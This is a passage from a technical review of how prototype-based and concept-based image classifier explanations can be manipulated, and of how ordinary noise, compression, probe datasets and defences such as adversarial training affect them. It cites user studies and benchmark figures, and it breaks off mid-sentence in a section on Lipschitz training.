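They also tried a simpler attack: using the car photographs for projection during training and assigning them to bird species at random. Each prototype can then be matched only to patches from cars assigned to its species, so the best available patch is usually less similar. The table shows accuracy on bird photographs, averaged over five runs, for three underlying transformers.

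| Transformer | Original bird prototypes | Cars, simple swap | Cars, best match and fine-tuning | Unseen bird species, best match and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% |

The full attack costs the two better networks only 2.5 and 1.5 percentage points. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest, loses 6.7.

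The attack works because ProtoViT compares angles between activations, and some car patches' activations point in nearly the same direction as a bird prototype. Suppose the attack replaces a prototype with the closest car patch, which is 20 degrees away. A bird patch that used to match perfectly, with a similarity of 1, now scores cos 20°, or about 0.94. For a prototype that covers four patches, the total falls from 4 to 3.76. The prototype still responds most strongly to much the same parts of birds, although its picture now shows a car.

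A classifier of this kind can also be right without a close match, because an image only needs to be closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of other classes. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) make this point in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They trained TesNet to distinguish seven groups of cats, dogs and similar animals with one prototype per group. It reached about 88% accuracy, even though the prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched.

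Some of the car-based network's accuracy may come from the new weights in its last layer. An image's similarities to 2,000 fixed vectors contain a lot of information about it, perhaps even if the vectors are random. Repeating the attack with random vectors would show how much the likeness between bird and car activations contributes to accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek also call for separating the effect of similarity from that of the final weights.

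In one of Baniecki and Biecek's examples, the network's main evidence that a bird is a least auklet is the match between its eye and a car headlight, which scores 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes link black wings to black car doors, or blue feathers to blue paint. Baniecki and Biecek warn that anyone who concludes from these matches that the network has learned "round and shiny" or "blue" is guessing. People make the same kind of guess when a prototype shows a bird, but are less likely to notice it.

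### The dispute over "interpretable by design"

Researchers commonly call a model interpretable if people can understand its reasoning directly, and explainable if a separate method can describe its behaviour afterwards. Supporters of ProtoPNet call it interpretable, but Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype-based networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They accept that prototypes are useful pictures for examining a network, as one might examine any other, but see no reason to prefer these networks for high-stakes decisions. They also worry that the label "interpretable" creates a false sense of security.

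The attacker needs full access to the model and its data. This rules out an outsider who can only submit photographs, but not the model's supplier or anyone who can tamper with the file before delivery. The argument about interpretability doesn't depend on an attacker's access, because it only requires that a network can run the same computation and classify birds well with prototypes that make no sense to a person.

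Accuracy does fall, but the loss is hard to detect without the original model. The car-based CaiT network reaches 85.7%, and the published figure for ProtoViT with that transformer is 85.8%, so a buyer who compared the two would find nothing wrong.

PIP-Net is a better counterexample. Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that it is safe from their replacement attack because it has no projection step. However, they did manage to attack it in another way, by keeping hidden triggers out of its explanations.

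People would probably recognize a car in a prototype that shows a whole headlight or door, but they would be less likely to recognize one in a small patch of blue paint. Baniecki and Biecek also tested a subtler replacement, using 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB-200-2011. CaiT's accuracy was almost the same as with cars. Someone looking at these prototypes would see ordinary bird parts, and would have to trace each patch to its source photograph to discover that it came from the wrong species.

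Each prototype is supposed to come from a training image of its own class. A network with replaced prototypes breaks this rule, but nothing in the finished network enforces it. After the attack, a reader can still follow the calculation from matches to class scores, but the pictures no longer explain what each match means. The design therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful prototypes. Several studies have tested whether people find ordinary prototypes meaningful.

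### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of prototype explanations and heat maps, with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for a single prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

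*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task with 60 participants per dataset. The EPIC method adds prototype explanations to a trained network without changing its predictions. The table shows the share of predictions that participants believed, for bird photographs only. Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, is included for comparison.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
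|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| InfoDisent | 80.7% | 57.3% |
| EPIC | 61.1% | 70.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. With EPIC, they believed wrong predictions more often than correct ones. ProtoPNet did comparatively well. Participants believed its correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, so its explanations contain some usable information.

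Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The data fit this account but don't establish it. The participants' scores on wrong ProtoPNet predictions varied so much that, with 50 people, the average can't be distinguished from guessing. The study also had no group without explanations, because with the class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. Participants may instead have assumed that computers are usually right. In either case, a reviewer who relied on these explanations would accept many errors.

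In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class, which reduces the temptation to agree with a single answer. For photographs the model classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

The participants still valued explanations. To choose a model without them, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. All the explanations in these studies were genuine, so people made these errors without anyone trying to mislead them.

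Some evidence suggests that well-chosen examples help people notice wrong predictions. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people who saw examples selected for their relevant features rated the correctness of wrong predictions at 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for people who saw ordinary nearest neighbours. Both groups rated correct predictions at about 4.3. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) also found that examples helped people catch a classifier's errors, although saliency maps helped more.

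### Whether the matches look similar

Davoodi and colleagues tested whether people see the similarities that six prototype-based classifiers compute on images of birds, cars and a small set of animal classes. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two prototypes, each beside the region it had matched in a photograph. They could choose the pair that looked more alike, both pairs or neither. The researchers used the prototypes that mattered most for each prediction and collected judgments on 1,984 comparisons.

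The workers accepted only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches as similar, and 43.0% of those from TesNet, the best network. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because a worker who found both pairs similar might have chosen only the closer one. In a separate test of the prototypes themselves, workers found 65.5% of ProtoPNet's and 95.2% of TesNet's acceptable as identifying parts of the animal or car. So a prototype can clearly show a bird's head and still be matched to something that doesn't look like that head.

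Kim, Meister and colleagues had also asked participants to rate the similarity of matches. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). The researchers also report no significant relationship for ProtoPNet, but this evidence is weaker. The correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value would mean agreement, and the reported p-values correspond to only ten data points, so a moderate relationship could easily fail to reach significance.

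Davoodi and colleagues got a very different result when they asked workers to guess which class the network had predicted. Workers who saw ProtoPNet's ten strongest prototypes, each with a relative score and its class number, were right 96.0% of the time. The researchers had removed images for which these ten prototypes alone would have led to a different prediction.

This shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's calculation, but not that they understand its pictures. A worker could get the answer by checking which class number appeared most often and with the highest scores, which would work even if every prototype showed a car.

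*This Looks Like Those* (2023) reports a test in which participants had to rely more on the pictures. They saw the explanations for the network's two most likely classes, without the class probabilities, and had to choose the one it had predicted. With ProtoPNet they were right 51.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The two tasks differ in other ways, and choosing between the two closest classes is harder. Even so, the contrast suggests that the 96% result came mostly from the class numbers and scores.

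In the same study, accuracy rose to 62.1% when each prototype came with several training patches instead of one, because people could look for what the patches had in common. That design also skips the projection step. In comparable tests that Borycki and colleagues list, participants were 60.0% accurate with PIP-Net and 67.9% accurate with *LucidPPN* (2024), which processes colour separately from shape and texture.

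People do better still when they only have to recognise what a prototype represents. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, asked 120 participants which of four regions in a new image matched a given prototype. They chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, a newer method that assigns each part of an image to exactly one concept, and 60% for PIP-Net, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

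### Clinicians and prototype explanations

Most of these participants were online workers judging birds, so specialists might use the explanations better. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found only one study in which clinicians used prototype explanations. In that study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each judged 65 images, first alone, then with the estimate of a ProtoPNet-based model, and finally with the model's explanation as well.

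The model's estimate reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. Four of the ten clinicians did worse with explanations, by 0.4 to 4.6 days. Average confidence rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but this may only reflect practice, since the clinicians were doing the task for the third time.

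Several clinicians noticed strange matches. One wrote that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another couldn't understand why some explanations referred to completely different stages of pregnancy, but that clinician's estimates still improved by 2.8 days, so noticing an odd match didn't necessarily stop a clinician from benefiting from the model. The sample is small, and estimating gestational age by eye was unfamiliar even to these specialists, who normally measure the head and consult a growth chart.

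### Deliberately misleading explanations

No known study has tested whether people notice deliberately altered prototypes, moved matches or changed concept scores. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) cites a report that found little research on users' trust after attacks. The nearest test with prototypes is in *ProDG* (2026), where participants chose between an explanation based on the classes the network ranked as most likely and one based on random classes. Their choices suggest that people can sometimes reject an unsuitable explanation, but the random explanation was not designed to look convincing.

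Experiments with other kinds of explanation suggest that manipulation can succeed. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) used misleading explanations to make domain experts trust a problematic model. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), an attacker altered explanations that showed how much each input feature mattered. People who saw the altered versions made less fair decisions, but found the explanations about as transparent and useful as genuine ones. Explanations that are not designed to persuade can also do harm. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a study with 1,150 participants, uninformative heat maps made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than they were with no explanation.

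An older experiment is closer to how prototypes appear on screen. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) showed people either whole adversarial images or only the patches an explanation tool had selected from them. For some images, people mostly rejected the wrong class when they saw the whole picture but accepted it when they saw only the patches. In one example, the network classified a jeep as an ambulance, and the selected region contained a red cross. Showing the full photograph behind each patch might therefore help people notice a replaced prototype or a misplaced match.

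If people accept only about 40% of ProtoPNet's most important matches as similar without any attack, about six matches in a typical list of ten look wrong. An attacker's match, such as a head prototype matched to a bird's stomach, would add one more wrong-looking match to the list, though it looks absurd when someone points it out. A reviewer who rejected every explanation with an odd match would have to reject almost all of them.

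## Measurements without an attacker: compression, noise and choice of data

Saving a photograph in another format, adding noise or choosing different example pictures can each change an explanation, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. These changes provide a baseline for judging attacks. If an attack changes a prototype match no more often than plain noise does, it is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker can do.

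### Compressed photographs

In the head-on-stomach attack, patches that look different got a high similarity score. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether patches that look alike always get a high score. They used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to shrink image files and leaves traces that people hardly notice. They compressed all the images of 100 randomly chosen bird species, out of 200, at a quality setting of 20%, left the other species' images unchanged, and trained three ProtoPNets on the mixed collection. A training set that combines photographs from two sources could contain a similar pattern by accident.

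For each test, they took a compressed photograph that the network classified correctly, noted the prototype with the highest similarity, and gave the network the same photograph without compression. In the printed examples, the similarity to that prototype drops sharply. Plots of the 75 strongest prototypes show that the top few generally differ between the two versions, so a viewer would see different matches for what looks like the same picture.

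Hoffmann and colleagues don't report an average drop. Some drop is likely whatever the cause, because details specific to one version of an image probably helped raise the prototype that ranks first among 2,000 for that version. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the rankings were less erratic in networks trained with random compression of images of all species.

The predictions changed too:

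| Base network | Ordinary training and test images | Half the species compressed in training and testing | Half compressed in training, none in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Accuracy falls from 80–82% to 45–50% when the test images are not compressed, so this experiment differs from an explanation attack, in which the predicted class stays the same. The entire loss falls on the 100 species whose images had been compressed, because the other 100 have identical images in both test sets and so receive identical predictions. If the affected species make up half of the test images, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. A network that started at about 80% on these species would then recognise fewer than one in five of the birds.

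The networks had learned to use compression as a shortcut, since it indicates which half of the species a bird belongs to and so halves the number of candidates. This probably explains why accuracy on the mixed test set is 2.6 to 4.7 points higher than after ordinary training.

The low similarity for an uncompressed photograph therefore reflects what the network computes. The explanation for the compressed photograph is the misleading one, because it shows a bird's head beside a similar head, with a high score, and does not indicate that the score depends partly on the compression.

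Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that such shortcuts often go unnoticed because test images tend to contain the same misleading pattern as the training images. Accuracy therefore stays high until someone uses the model elsewhere. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers instead of the lungs. An auditor who tested the bird networks only on images prepared like the training set would find plausible matches and higher accuracy than usual.

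### Consistency and stability of prototypes

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) introduced two scores, consistency and stability, in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* to measure how often matches change across a whole test set. Both scores use the CUB-200-2011 labels for the positions of 15 body parts, such as the back, breast, eye and leg. For each prototype and image, the researchers draw a 72 × 72 pixel box around the point of highest similarity and list the body parts inside it. The box covers about a tenth of a 224 × 224 image.

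- Consistency is the share of prototypes that stay with one body part. A prototype counts if the same part lies in its box in at least 80% of the test images of its species.
- Stability is the share of test images for which the list of parts stays exactly the same after the researchers add noise, averaged over all prototypes.

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Depending on how the pixel values are scaled, that equals either 51 of the 255 brightness levels, which is easy to see, or about 11. In both cases, roughly half or more of the pixel values change by over 8 levels, the usual limit on how much an attack may change each value.

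Across five base networks, ProtoPNet scored 15.1% to 31.6% for consistency and 53.8% to 60.4% for stability. Most of its prototypes therefore don't mark the same body part on different birds. One yellow-billed cuckoo prototype, for example, marks the wing in some images and the belly or feet in others. The stability scores mean that noise changes the parts in the box in 40% to 46% of cases.

The stability score can be too strict or too lenient. If the box shifts slightly and loses an eye at its edge, the match counts as unstable, although a viewer would hardly notice. If the box moves from one patch of background to another, the list is empty both times and the match counts as stable. The score also does not take the predicted class into account, so some of the changes may accompany a changed prediction.

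Researchers still use both scores. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts them to FunnyBirds, another dataset with exact part labels. The most recent comparison on real birds is in *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, August 2026), which introduces a network whose prototypes are fixed directions chosen before training. At each location in the image, the network assigns the prototypes shares that add up to 1, then keeps each prototype's highest share.

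| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| ProtoTree | 16.4% | 23.2% |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9% | 58.8% |
| ProtoPool | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% |
| OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% |

The table shows progress since ProtoPNet, but the comparison isn't fair. The figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool match Huang and colleagues' results with ResNet-152, while OPAL uses the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. The table also omits Huang and colleagues' own improved network, which reached 62.1% for consistency and 70.8% for stability with ResNet-152. Including it would move OPAL from second to third for consistency.

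A test within OPAL gives cleaner evidence that design matters, because the base network stays the same. When Carretero and colleagues removed both the competition between prototypes and the step that keeps only the highest share, stability fell from 75.9% to 65.1% and consistency from 50.5% to 40.3%, while accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%. Huang and colleagues found that more accurate prototype networks generally score higher on both measures, but this result shows that a developer who checks only accuracy can miss a large loss of stability.

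### The choice of probe dataset

Concept methods depend on a set of labelled images, often called a probe dataset, from which the analyst takes the concept images and comparison images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used two probe datasets to explain the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103.

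They first used a simple method that predicts the network's output from the concepts present in each image. These were the most important concepts for three scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

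The bedroom explanations both include the bed, but the hockey arena explanations have nothing in common. A second method labels each neuron with the concept it responds to most. About half of the 123 neurons examined received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239 was labelled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then computed CAVs for 32 concepts from each dataset, using logistic regression on the network's second-to-last layer. The CAVs separated images with and without the concept well in both datasets, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, an angle of about 85 degrees. Two random directions in this layer's 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04. Even without an attacker, the two CAVs for a concept such as "box" or "rock" were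 therefore almost as unrelated as two random directions.

Part of this gap may come from the linear classifier, which tilts the CAV in response to unrelated variation in the images. CAVs computed as differences of means might agree better. But the datasets also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

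Neither ADE20k nor Pascal represents the network's training images well. Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the network's last layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, even though it could use all the network's internal features rather than just the named concepts. They recommend choosing probe images that resemble the training data.

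Even with suitable images, the way concepts occur together can distort their measured importance. Rane and colleagues audited a skin-cancer model for reliance on a timestamp that appeared in none of its training images, so the timestamp's true importance was zero. They kept the model the same and varied how often the timestamp appeared with another artifact in the audit images. The classic CAV method gave the timestamp between 0.5% and 11% of the total importance, with large swings between similar audit datasets. An equal split among the 18 concepts and classes would have given it 5.6%.

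### Random samples and layers

TCAV scores also vary when the analyst draws a new sample of images for the same concept from the same source. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) computed 30 CAVs per concept and measured the standard deviation of the resulting sign scores. They compared two methods for computing CAVs, the support vector machine, which is TCAV's default, and the difference of means. They used skin-lesion concepts, such as irregular streaks, and the ImageNet concept of stripes, the latter tested on zebras, lions, leopards and tigers.

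| Network | Skin lesions, support vector machine | Skin lesions, difference of means | Stripes, support vector machine | Stripes, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

For a score between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.31 is very large. A skin feature could look important in one run and neutral in the next. The difference of means is steadier in all six comparisons, though still noisy for skin lesions in DenseNet-121.

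Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over many runs. Averaging 30 independent runs reduces a standard deviation of 0.27 to about 0.05. For a stable CAV rather than a stable score, they recommend using one large sample of comparison images.

An average score can hide large differences between runs. Aslam and colleagues tested whether neckties matter to a network that classifies celebrities in photographs as blonde or non-blonde. Very few blonde people in the dataset wear a necktie, so it should count as evidence for "non-blonde". With the support vector machine, the scores at one late layer of Inception-v3 had an average of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507, exactly what 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would produce. An analyst who saw only the average would call the concept neutral, although each run probably gave a score at one extreme or the other.

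In the pooling layer that follows, the same concept scored 1.000 in every run. This is partly because only a linear layer comes after the pooling layer, so the gradient of the class score is the same for every image. The sensitivity S is then a single number for the whole class, and the sign score from any one CAV must be 0 or 1. A score of 1 in this layer shows that S is positive, but S may be tiny.

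Scores can differ between layers even when the CAVs are stable. For faces in DenseNet-121, difference-of-means scores in the last convolutional layer differed from those in the pooling layer by 0.8 on average, close to the maximum of 1. One layer earlier, the difference was only 0.001. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) also found concepts whose scores were inconsistent across layers for the ImageNet classes car wheel, dock, sidewalk and lionfish.

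### Ordinary variation compared with attacks

The attack by He and colleagues raised the sign score of dots for zebras by 0.44, which is clearly larger than ordinary sampling variation. They used ten comparison sets, and averaging ten runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.10 for skin lesions in DenseNet-121 and about 0.04 for stripes in Inception-v3. An analyst who ran TCAV only once might attribute such a change to chance, since it is only about 1.4 times the standard deviation of a single run for skin lesions. The comparison is rough because the networks and concepts differ.

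The attack's effect isn't larger than the effect of choosing another layer. With the support vector machine, the necktie score rose by 0.55, from 0.45 in the last convolutional layer of DenseNet-121 to 1.00 in the pooling layer. The choice of probe dataset can matter as much. In the two-dimensional corgi example, turning the CAV by 19 degrees was enough to reverse the sign of the response, while Ramaswamy and colleagues found that switching from ADE20k to Pascal turned real CAVs by about 85 degrees. They compared CAVs rather than TCAV scores, so it is unclear how many signs would have changed.

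A comparison with random noise casts doubt on the 93.0% success rate of the head-on-stomach attack on prototypes with ResNet-34. If the five attempts on each image were independent, that rate corresponds to about 41% per match. Random noise changed the body parts in the box for 46% of matches in a ProtoPNet with the same base network. By the same calculation, this would count as success on about 95% of images.

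Without a noise control, we can't tell how much the optimisation contributed to the 93.0%. Noise isn't necessarily as effective as the attack, because the noise was probably stronger, the stability score counts small shifts of the box, and the five strongest matches in an image are probably harder to dislodge than the average match. Noise also can't be used to move a match to a chosen place.

If random noise often changes an explanation, an attacker limited to changes of the same size can change it at least as often by trying noise patterns until one works. Poor stability under noise is therefore good evidence of vulnerability to attacks of that size.

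Stability under random noise is weak evidence of security against an attacker, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose that each has the same small influence on a similarity score and that the effects add up. If every value moves up or down at random by the same amount, the typical total effect is proportional to the square root of 150,528, or about 388. An attacker who changes each value by that same amount, but picks the helpful direction, gets an effect proportional to 150,528, which is about 388 times as large. In a real network the advantage is smaller, because pixels differ in influence and their effects don't simply add up, but it can still be large.

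Huang and colleagues also computed stability with a version of PGD that disturbs the similarity maps, and report that the results agree with those for random noise. Noise may therefore be reasonable for ranking networks, even if it underestimates how far an attacker could move their matches. Noise tests do not cover attacks on training. PIP-Net has the highest stability in the OPAL comparison, 89.7%, but Baniecki and Biecek still kept hidden triggers out of its explanations.

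Because TCAV results vary between probe datasets and layers, a dishonest developer could also run TCAV with several combinations and publish only the one that makes an unwanted concept look unimportant. Checking the image files for tampering would not reveal this, because the developer would not have altered any of them.

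## Trials of defences

Most defences against explanation attacks change how developers train the classifier. Some add altered images to the training data, and others penalise the network for reacting strongly to small changes in an image. Researchers have also tried more stable ways to compute the concept activation vectors used for concept scores, and have proposed using unusual scores to detect altered images.

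A defence that keeps the predicted class stable doesn't necessarily protect the explanation, because an explanation attack can succeed without changing the class. Testing against a weak attack makes any defence look effective. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports that Croce and Hein retested 49 defences against misclassification with a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported for all but one, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

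### Adversarial training of ProtoPNets

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images altered to fool it. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fast version, which alters each training image with a single gradient step that increases the classification error, up to a limit of 8/255. After ten epochs of this training, they repeated their match-moving attack on the defended networks.

| | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, defended | ResNet-34, ordinary | ResNet-34, defended |
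|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 75.8% | 56.3% | 79.6% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy under an attack on the class | 0.0% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Images with a moved match | 99.5% | 34.0% | 93.0% | 27.0% |

Training on altered images worked against the match-moving attack, even though those images target the predicted class and the attack doesn't. It probably worked because a network can only keep its predicted class steady by keeping its activations fairly steady, and the prototype distances depend on those activations.

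If the five attempts on each image were independent, the success rate per match would fall from about 65% to 8% for ResNet-18 and from 41% to 6% for ResNet-34. An attacker who needs to move one particular match would then usually fail.

The defence roughly doubles the error rate on ordinary bird photographs. But with ResNet-18, the share of all test images that are classified correctly and whose five strongest matches all withstand the attack rises from about 0.4% to 37%. With ResNet-34, it rises from about 6% to 43%.

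The test was reasonably demanding because Hoffmann and colleagues computed new alterations with the gradients of the defended networks, instead of reusing images that had fooled the original ones. However, they drew each network's 200 test images from those it classified correctly. The defended networks classify fewer images correctly, so their samples probably contained birds that were easier to classify.

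### JPEG augmentation

Because the compression experiment had no attacker, its remedy is simple. Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training image a 50% chance of JPEG compression, regardless of species, so compression no longer indicated which half of the species a bird belonged to.

This closed the gap in accuracy of 31 to 36 percentage points between the two test sets. The networks became 1 to 2 points more accurate on the uncompressed images than on the half-compressed set. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on uncompressed images rose by 0.6 points for ResNet-18 but fell by 1.9 points for ResNet-34 and 0.1 points for VGG-19.

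The matches also became less erratic in plots for three photographs, but Hoffmann and colleagues say the problem is "not completely resolved".

The remedy may also be less effective on a training set that already contains the flaw. The defended networks appear to have learned from the ordinary photographs, not the half-compressed collection. If half the species had only compressed photographs, randomly compressing the rest would still leave a clue, because any uncompressed image would show a species from the other half. A developer would need to compress all the images or find uncompressed originals.

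Network design can also make matches more stable under random noise, as in OPAL. However, Carretero and colleagues did not test a deliberate attack, and they warn against generalising from a single dataset.

### Robust concept learning

Sinha and colleagues designed robust concept learning to protect the list of concepts that a bottleneck model predicts. During training, they repeatedly alter each image x to make the concept predictions as wrong as possible within a budget:

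x̃ ← x̃ + ε · sign(∇ℓ(g(x̃), c))

Here x̃ is the altered image, g(x̃) is its predicted concepts, c is the list of true concepts, ℓ is the concept error, and ε is the step size. The model then learns from both the original and the altered image. Each altered image keeps its original concept labels, so the training mainly teaches the model to give the same answer when the pixels change slightly, although Sinha and colleagues describe the altered images as filling gaps in the training data.

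They combined this with a hybrid schedule that trains only the concept part for the first half of the epochs and the whole model afterwards. The middle column below shows the effect of the schedule alone.

| | Joint training | Hybrid schedule | Hybrid schedule with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts erased, birds | 66% | 59% | 23% |
| Concepts erased, X-rays | 62% | 54% | 1% |
| Overlap after confounding, birds | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
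| Species error without an attack | 19% | 21% | 28% |
| Concept error without an attack, birds | 13% | 11% | 18% |

The altered images account for most of the protection and most of the loss of accuracy. The defended bird model gets about 20 of 112 attributes wrong per photograph, compared with about 15 under joint training, so its explanations are harder to manipulate but less accurate even without an attack. On X-rays, the error in the severity grade rises from 0.38 to 0.45, while the error in the clinical features falls slightly, from 0.58 to 0.53.

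The results for introducing false concepts are inconsistent. For the same defended bird model and the same budget, one table gives 23% and another 7%, compared with 33% under joint training. The 7% may be a copying error, because it appears beside a retention rate of 61% and the paper reports the same pair of figures for the confounding attack. The 23% is also doubtful, because its table gives only 12% and 14% for larger budgets.

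The X-ray result is surprisingly good. Doubling the budget raises the erasure rate from 62% to 74% on the undefended model, but the rate stays at 1% on the defended one. The defence also reduces the average change in a clinical reading under the confounding attack from 0.57 to 0.0019. Either the defended model barely reacts to small changes in the image, or the gradient search has stalled and a different search would do better. Sinha and colleagues could have checked by testing the defended model on images altered to attack an undefended one, but they report no such test.

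The attacks used the defended models' gradients but were not redesigned to get around the defence. The search also stops when the predicted class changes, so if a defended model's prediction changes sooner, the attack ends earlier and the model's concepts look more robust than they are.

### SPECTRA and the required perturbation

In May 2026, Sridhar proposed SPECTRA, which trains a bottleneck model so that its concept scores must move further before the class changes. The experiments used 15 bird species and 312 concepts, with a linear layer that computes the class from the concepts. For such a layer, the shortest shift that brings class t level with the true class y has the length

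‖δ‖ = (lead of y over t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖

where w_t and w_y are the weights that the two classes give to the concepts. SPECTRA adds a reward for making this length larger. The abstract reports that the required perturbation rises from 0.46 to over 4,200, with accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. The results table shows that these two figures belong to different models:

| Strength of the reward | Accuracy | Required perturbation |
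|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

The loss of two percentage points goes with a perturbation of 14.30. The model with a perturbation above 4,200 loses more than ten points.

The larger number, which is in the thousands, can't be the length of the shortest shift in concept scores that changes the class of a correctly classified bird. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. Replacing the bird's scores with those of any bird that the model assigns to a different species changes the class, so the shortest shift is no longer than 17.7.

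The calculation may explain the figure. By default, Sridhar's algorithm looks for a shift that puts the target class ahead of all 14 others by the same small amount. An attacker only needs the target class to come out ahead, by any margins, and the shortest shift that achieves this can be far shorter than the one the algorithm finds. The average may also include birds from species that the model no longer predicts.

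Vanishing gradients could also explain very high robustness figures. If a network's output barely changes when a given image is altered slightly, PGD has no useful direction to follow and can fail to find a successful alteration even though one exists. Weak searches have misled researchers before. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* recounts that defensive distillation appeared to reduce attack success to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner reached 100% with a different search.

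SPECTRA's main result is calculated from a formula, without a search that vanishing gradients could distort. But a flat response may still make the resulting number large. If the concepts have nearly the same weights for two classes, they have little effect on which of the two is predicted. The denominator in the formula is then small, so the required shift is large. The fall in accuracy to 46.0% at the highest setting is consistent with this, though Sridhar doesn't report the weights.

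The only evidence from altered pixels is two example photographs, one attacked with PGD and one with random noise. In both, the undefended model changes its prediction and SPECTRA doesn't. Two examples can't rule out vanishing gradients as the reason PGD failed. A proper test would run PGD on the difference between the raw class scores, restart it from many points, and try images altered to fool the undefended model.

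Sridhar argues that a larger shift in the concepts requires a larger change in the pixels. This is true only if the part of the network that predicts concepts from pixels doesn't become more sensitive, and Sridhar neither limits nor measures that sensitivity. As printed, the algorithm calculates the reward from the true concept labels, so it acts directly on the final layer and not on the part that predicts concepts.

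SPECTRA aims to protect the predicted class, but this could make explanation attacks easier. The further the concept scores can move without changing the class, the more concepts an attacker can erase or introduce.

### Lipschitz training

A limit on how much a network can stretch distances would restrict every attack of a given size, whatever search the attacker used. Write φ(x) for the activation of image x. The network is L-Lipschitz if, for any two images x and y,

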